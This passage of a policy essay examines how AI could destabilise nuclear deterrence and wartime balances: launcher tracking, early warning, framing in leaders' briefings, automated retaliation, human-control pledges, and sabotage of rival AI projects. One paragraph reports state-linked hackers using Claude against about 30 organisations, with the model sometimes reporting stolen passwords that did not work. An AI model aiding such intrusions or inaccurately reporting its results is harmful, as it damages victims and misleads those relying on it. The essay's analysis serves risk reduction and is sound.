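An AI surveillance system can alarm a country's rival even if it can't see everything. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a warning, based on work at RAND, that such a system might convince the rival that it was vulnerable to a disarming first strike. The rival has to guess how good the system is, and a cautious government will assume it is very good.

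That government could scatter its launchers, let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or prepare to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. All three make retaliation more certain and mistakes more likely. The risk from delegation also builds up over a long war. In an invented example, if 20 commanders can each fire alone, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so wrongly in any month, the chance of at least one wrongful launch is 0.2 per cent in a one-month crisis and about 5 per cent over two years.

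Some past cases suggest that governments can tolerate partial vulnerability in their nuclear forces. The Americans followed some Soviet submarines, and the Soviet Union did not respond by firing its missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), India attacked infrastructure linked to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in 2025. India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site, and Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons. But the submarine tracking took place in peacetime and the 2025 fighting lasted four days, so neither case shows how a government would react after losing launchers every week for months.

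### What months of war would do to tracking

A side searching for mobile launchers has more to learn from in wartime. Tired crews reuse the same bridges and hiding places, and supply lorries have to travel to the launchers. But a force that scatters at the start of a war also abandons the habits that software learned to recognise in peacetime, and it will change its habits again if it keeps losing launchers. The searcher may also not know which of its identifications were right. If a pilot hits a decoy and reports a launcher, the software learns to identify similar decoys as launchers.

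Losing satellites would make mobile launchers much harder to track, because the area to search grows with the square of the time between passes. If 24 satellites pass over a region one hour apart, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometres by the next pass. If the enemy destroys every second satellite, the gap doubles to two hours and the area grows to about 20,000 square kilometres. A side that can replace its satellites, or buy images from companies with hundreds of them, might therefore track launchers much better in the sixth month of a war than in the first, while a side that can't might track them much worse.

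A government whose nuclear launchers are being hunted would see little beyond its own losses, so it would not know whether the enemy had tracked down a launcher or hit it by chance. If a bomb aimed at an air-defence radar happened to destroy a nuclear launcher nearby, the government might conclude that the enemy could now find all its launchers.

### AI in early warning

Early-warning systems use satellites to detect missile launches and then radar to detect the missiles in flight. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Five missiles seemed far too few for a real attack, and the radars showed nothing. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on clouds as rocket flames.

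AI might have recognised the sunlight that a Soviet warning system mistook for missiles in 1983. It can also compare data from many sensors faster than people can, which would give leaders more time to decide during the roughly 30 minutes a missile takes to fly between continents. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation if governments understand the risks better. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on, so engineers would have to use simulations, and the software might fail in situations they had not thought to simulate.

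Combining the sensors can also remove a safeguard. Petrov could check the satellites against the radars because the two worked separately. Suppose each system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will give false alarms on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one program processes the data from both, and a tenth of the satellite false alarms now produce a matching radar alarm, this will happen about once in 27 years. AI should therefore be safer as an extra check on each sensor than as the only system assessing all of them.

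A long conventional war would make the task easier in one way, because the software could learn from thousands of conventional missile launches. But no sensor can detect whether a DF-26 carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and the war would have damaged some of the satellites and radars. Unlike Petrov, who was on duty in peacetime, the remaining officers would also be expecting a nuclear attack.

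### What AI adds to a leader's briefing

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that AI will flood leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on technology and security. They think AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if it never recommended a strike and everything it reported were true. In one example, software correctly detects that missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation.

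Their main evidence concerns what they call psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no more American troops killed. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support was 31.6 per cent for the smaller strike and 27.6 per cent for the larger one.

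The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. The 100,000 deaths seemed more acceptable beside 2 million. Slovic and Lin take this to mean that the options people are shown affect their choice. Software that can produce twenty strike plans in a minute will nearly always produce one that looks moderate compared with the rest. Presidents and generals might think harder about the consequences than the people surveyed, but they have the same kind of minds.

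Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an enemy would respond to an attack. Robert Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, agrees that humans must make the decision, and he would treat the prediction as one input among several. He imagines a model of China's leaders, their aims and their forces. Asked about destroying a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons, it might give these chances:

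| China's response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

A planner who had thought of the strike as purely conventional would learn that it carried a 12 per cent chance of nuclear attack, which could be very useful. Peters wants to avoid the danger that led to China's entry into the Korean War.

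Nobody could check the 12 per cent estimate, because China has never suffered such an attack. If the true chance of a nuclear reply were 10 per cent, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance of 30 similar attacks in a row passing without one, so it would take roughly 30 attacks with no nuclear reply to show that 10 per cent was too high. The language models in the crisis tests also gave different advice depending on which country was named, and often gave contradictory answers when asked again. Peters writes that if AI predicts an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. No one has shown that AI predicts nuclear decisions better than people can, or that human experts predict them well.

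A long war would make an AI model's predictions more persuasive without making its predictions about nuclear use more reliable. After a year, military staff could check hundreds of the model's forecasts about conventional attacks against what happened. If it did well, they would start to trust it, and they would probably trust its nuclear forecasts too, even though it had no track record on them.

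Peters disagrees with Slovic and Lin less than their papers' titles suggest. His tool is meant to inform leaders, while they worry about what leaders do with accurate information. The best compromise is probably to ask AI for reasons before numbers. An officer could ask why Beijing might see a strike on a particular radar as the start of a nuclear attack. Experts can check the answer, and one good reason may be enough to take the radar off the target list.

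### Threats that a machine would carry out

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automatic retaliation system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could not contact the leadership, it passed authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call this system defensive and note that two American writers want one for the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more that a government might automate its threats in order to get away with an invasion.

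An enemy may doubt a nuclear threat that would be suicidal to carry out. A leader can make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, which has no instinct for self-preservation, much as a driver in a game of chicken can throw away the steering wheel. Schelling's threats that leave something to chance also rely on giving up some control, but in most of them a person can still refuse to fire.

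*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation makes such threats more believable. Participants in Britain read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is switched on. The table shows how the answers changed with automation.

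| Participants | Expected chance that Russia carries out the threat | Support for using force anyway | Expected chance of a nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant change (about 39% either way) | About 9 points lower | No significant change |

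In the 2023 survey, 20 per cent strongly opposed using force against the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent for force against the ordinary one. Between 42 and 47 per cent still supported it. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which may be why the effect on support was less clear.

Automation made the MPs less willing to fight without making them think a nuclear attack more likely, which is odd. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates, or thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. The study's design may also have affected the result. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order, and Slovic and Lin's survey shows that seeing two options together can change how people judge each of them. All three studies lend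 some support to the idea that automation helps a blackmailer, but the support is inconsistent and comes from questionnaires.

The participants also knew that the system was on. A real enemy would have to rely on the blackmailer's word or its own spies, and a blackmailer has good reason to claim that the system is running while keeping a secret way to stop it. If the enemy suspects this, the threat is no more credible than an ordinary one. If the blackmailer really has given up control, nobody can correct a mistake.

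Automated nuclear launch would be especially dangerous in a long war, because the small daily chance of firing on a false signal would add up, and battle damage to the sensors would probably raise it. Automation would also remove the flexibility that has helped to contain the war in Ukraine. A machine programmed with the conditions in Russia's nuclear doctrine might have fired when Ukraine's actions met some of them.

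### Pledges of human control

Governments have mostly promised not to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as ThePrint reported. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees the statement as evidence of a growing international consensus. The statement did not define human control or include a way to verify it.

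How many nuclear-armed states have made such a promise depends on what counts as a promise. Schwartz and Horowitz list the United States, China, Britain and France, and say that Russia has made no such pledge. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states in June 2025, while the AI Frontiers article mentioned earlier counted seven. If only formal commitments count, the number is zero. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, writes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI launch decisions but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

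The Trump administration also says it supports human control. But Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico that the Pentagon seemed to have no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command, according to Futurism.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (Fortune, 2026) reports that they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that officials were to begin a dialogue on superintelligence by November. The Fortune article mentions no new pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. The incident channel could still matter in a war if the other side answers, because one government might need to explain a false alarm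 like the one about the Chinese ship.

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France also requires human involvement in actions critical to "informing" that decision. Neither covers AI that picks targets for conventional missiles. An American officer could use such AI to find and destroy a Chinese launcher, a warning radar and a submarine in one week, with a human approving every strike. China's president would then make a nuclear decision himself, but in a situation that AI had helped to create. SIPRI cites entanglement as the reason that conventional uses of AI matter to nuclear decisions.

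The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into practical safeguards. The association had earlier proposed technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" to block AI actions that would lead to nuclear escalation. Perry World House thinks such agreements could last, because armed forces absorb new technology much more slowly than companies invent it. But a firebreak inside a nuclear command system would not stop a conventional missile from hitting a warning radar. To prevent that, governments would have to agree not to attack certain targets, however they found them. In a war over Taiwan, those targets would include the DF-26 launchers, which American commanders would want to destroy first.

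## How AI shifts the balance of power during a war

In a short war each side fights with the weapons it already has. A long war gives both sides time to design new weapons, build factories and rewrite software, so a country can win after starting badly. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. AI could speed up much of this work. But a government that expects its enemy's AI to pull ahead has a reason to escalate before that happens.

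### Drones, shells and factories

The number of targets a drone force hits depends on how many drones it has and what share of them hit. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, which would triple the number of hits if nothing else changed. By Bondar's figures, software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight made the drones that carried it about five times as likely to hit their targets, a larger gain than tripling their number would bring.

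The enemy can undo such gains quickly. The Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. The analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that Russian jamming cut this to 6 per cent within six weeks. Ukrainian drone makers often answer new jamming within weeks, because they hear directly from front-line units and can change a drone's radio or software themselves. AI systems that write and test code could shorten this to days, though somebody would still have to test each change by flying the drone against real jammers.

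AI can speed up the planning of weapons production much more than production itself. In December 2025 the US Navy announced that it would spend $448 million on Palantir software to manage shipbuilding. In a trial at a submarine builder, the software cut the time needed to plan a work schedule from 160 hours to under ten minutes. Building the submarine still takes years. If planning takes up 5 per cent of that time, doing it instantly would raise output by only about 5 per cent. AI can also search through thousands of designs for a missile motor, but it can't replace a missing plant. The United States closed its last TNT factory in 1986 and didn't order a new one until 2024.

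The Pentagon's drone programmes show the same delay. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon promised in August 2023 to have thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had received only hundreds by the deadline. A later programme, Drone Dominance, was to start with 30,000 small drones at about $5,000 each and end with an order for 150,000 at about $2,300 each, a thirtieth as many as Ukraine planned to buy in 2025.

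Fearon expects such delays to continue even with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of important tasks at least as well as people. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, he suggests that AGI's biggest military effect may come from making one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's. He thinks this depends more on politics and organisation than on the AI. If he is right, better software for existing weapons would matter most in the first months of a war and better factories only after a year or more.

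Cyber operations depend much less on factories. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. Models have improved a lot since then, but defenders can use them too. Fearon thinks that if both sides can get into each other's military networks, commanders will be less sure that complicated operations will work, which should make them a little more cautious. If only one side can, its conventional attacks could become much more effective for a while.

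### Acting before the enemy's lead grows

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's commitment problem to the race for superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks). *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports similar behavior in strategy games about AI, where governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used force to stop the leader.

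Attacking an enemy's data centres is easier to justify once a war has begun. In the earlier example, a state fought if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than the two sides' combined costs of 0.2. Suppose the enemy's AI might lower that chance by 0.3, and an attack now would prevent this. A state at peace should attack only if it thinks the shift is more than 67 per cent likely. If the states are already at war, and bombing a few data centres would add only 0.05 to their combined costs, a likelihood above 17 per cent is enough. The state could also respond by launching an offensive early or bringing in an ally.

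During the Second World War, the Allies acted on a similar fear, that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at Vemork in Norway that made heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a reactor. American bombers attacked the plant that November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the remaining heavy water, killing 14 Norwegians. By 1942, German officials had already stopped expecting a bomb in time for the war. Both sides were already bombing cities, so the raids crossed no important threshold, but an attack on a research programme in the enemy's homeland might do so in a limited war.

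### Why the shift may not come

A government today could misjudge a rival's AI as badly as the Allies misjudged the German bomb. Even a real lead in AI models may not become a lead in weapons. Suppose one country builds a new model in January and needs 18 months to put it to military use. Its rival builds an equally good model six months later but needs only ten months. The rival's forces would then have their model two months sooner. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, thinks China might choose to follow closely behind the United States in this way, in which case attacking American AI companies would only destroy work it hoped to copy. RAND has also suggested that countries that don't develop advanced AI first could pull ahead later if they cope better with the disruption it causes.

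Fearon doubts that even a large lead in AI would let one nuclear power conquer another. An attacker could not test a plan to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and a worried enemy could find other ways to deliver a bomb. He also expects better targeting to favour defenders, because attackers are exposed as they cross ground. These arguments weaken the most extreme motive for a preventive attack, the fear of being conquered. They do less to ease fears about Taiwan, since Fearon accepts that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an invasion.

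*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds political reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them fighting a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But in a war, data centres that are helping the enemy choose targets do not look harmless. Mueller also stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a false report of a breakthrough could be as dangerous as a real breakthrough.

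### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March, the second day of the 2026 war, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In a statement quoted in Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, AWS said that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a strike close to the third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Some reports said instead that Iran struck all three. Water from the firefighting caused further damage.

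AWS divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep operating if one fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

Iran's motives and the military effect are less certain. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain attack was deliberate and meant to reveal how such centres support enemy forces. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including its use of Claude for some intelligence tasks, but that it was not publicly known whether the attacks had disrupted this work. In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American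 strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and a new outage could not have confirmed the claim because Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data centre in Abu Dhabi.

The confirmed attacks show that drones can shut down commercial data centres for months. The attacks are poor evidence that a country can slow its enemy's AI this way, because most American data centres are in the United States, far beyond Iran's reach. China could reach them with long-range missiles, but the United States might mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

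### Taiwan's chip plants, power and cables

The most concentrated part of AI's physical infrastructure is chipmaking in Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. An enemy could stop the plants without bombing them by cutting off Taiwan's natural gas. The plants need constant electricity, and Taiwan generates nearly half of its electricity from gas but stores only about 11 days' supply. American plants could not fully replace the Taiwanese ones. In late 2025, Nvidia's most advanced chips from TSMC's Arizona factory still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory.

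Two American scholars, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, proposed in 2021 that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded, so that China would gain less by winning. The threat would deter China less if Chinese leaders came to believe AI would decide the war. American companies design or buy most of the AI chips made in Taiwan, so China might then want the plants to stop production even if it could not capture them.

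Attacks on power supplies and undersea cables can also slow AI, but they do wider damage. Large power transformers can take two years or more to replace, and a strike on a power station near a data centre could also black out hospitals and military bases. Cutting cables is easier to deny, because anchors and fishing gear accidentally damage 150 to 200 cables in a typical year. In February 2023 Chinese ships cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands within a week, and the islanders had very slow internet for about 50 days. Taiwan never proved that the cuts were deliberate.

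### Chip export controls in wartime

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, although it has both tightened and loosened the rules. These controls put a different kind of pressure on China than the oil embargo put on Japan in 1941, because chips keep working after sales stop. If a tenth of the working chips fail each year, 73 per cent are still running after three years, so a cut-off sets no clear deadline for acting. But it widens the gap in computing power every year if the other side keeps buying chips, and expecting to fall further behind makes a preventive attack tempting.

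In a war, Washington would probably stop all chip sales to China, keep Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad, and press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing chipmaking machines in China. Beijing could retaliate by withholding raw materials. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which arms makers use in missiles and radars. After China began to require export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, some foreign car factories shut down within weeks. A complete export ban during a war would slow the rebuilding of American missile stocks, prolonging the shortage that made nuclear weapons look useful in the CNAS games.

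A total cut-off would also remove one of China's reasons for restraint. As long as China can buy some chips made in Taiwan, or hopes to again, it loses something by bombing the plants. Once it has no such hope, the plants only supply its enemies. Washington might therefore do better to hold back some of this pressure, so that it still has something left to threaten.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

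*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence based on fear of a rival's AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then led Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. They argue that no major power would let another gain or lose control of a superintelligence, because either outcome would threaten its own survival. Each state should therefore expect its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

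They doubt that a state could protect its project. Building data centres underground might take three to five times as long as normal and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get in. The table shows their ladder of sabotage and how each step might look to a government already at war.

| Step | Example | How it might look during a war |
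|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading AI developers' messages | Ordinary spying, which warns nobody |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a model's training so that it performs badly | A software fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | The start of an attack on the power grid |
| Physical attack | Missiles against data centres or power plants | A strike on the homeland |
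| Broader hostilities | Threats to targets unrelated to AI | More of the same war |

To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks so that they rarely need missiles. They also want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, perhaps carried out by AI systems that would not reveal a company's secrets.

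Critics object to the comparison with nuclear deterrence because progress in AI, unlike a nuclear attack, is not obvious. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Mueller notes that neither side may know in advance how large an attack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and that attackers who expect to stay hidden are hard to deter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that the arrangement would be temporary as chips and algorithms improve, and says eventual escalation is plausible. It also finds that an unrestrained race raises the risk of nuclear escalation, but does not say whether the race or the arrangement is worse.

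AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that intelligence agencies and cyber commands will spy on rival projects and prepare attacks anyway, since that is their job. It also argues that threatening sabotage is self-defence, not coercion. The first point is convincing, but it shows only that states will be able to sabotage each other, which is not enough to make them stop at the same point. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates this with a game-theory model. In its simplest version, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other although both would gain more from cooperating, and adding the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable.

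The proposal looks weakest in a war already under way. A threat of sabotage works only if the other side believes it will be left alone if it holds back, and an enemy at war can't offer much assurance of that. The same data centres might be training new models and helping to choose targets, so a government that paused its AI work could lose battles. Inspectors would have to leave. The attacker might also intend only to stop a dangerous AI project, but the victim could mistake the sabotage for the start of a campaign against its whole economy.

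Other proposals try to reduce the fear itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could credibly promise not to overpower its rivals if it gained a decisive lead. It concludes that such a promise could work if the rivals were uncertain of the danger, but would be hard to make credible if they were very sure of it. War would make them more certain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines mutual restraint with resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. Because resilience needs no trust between enemies, it could still work after a war began. Spreading data centres among allies would make each one less worth attacking, but it would also put targets in more countries, as Bahrain and the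 Emirates found.
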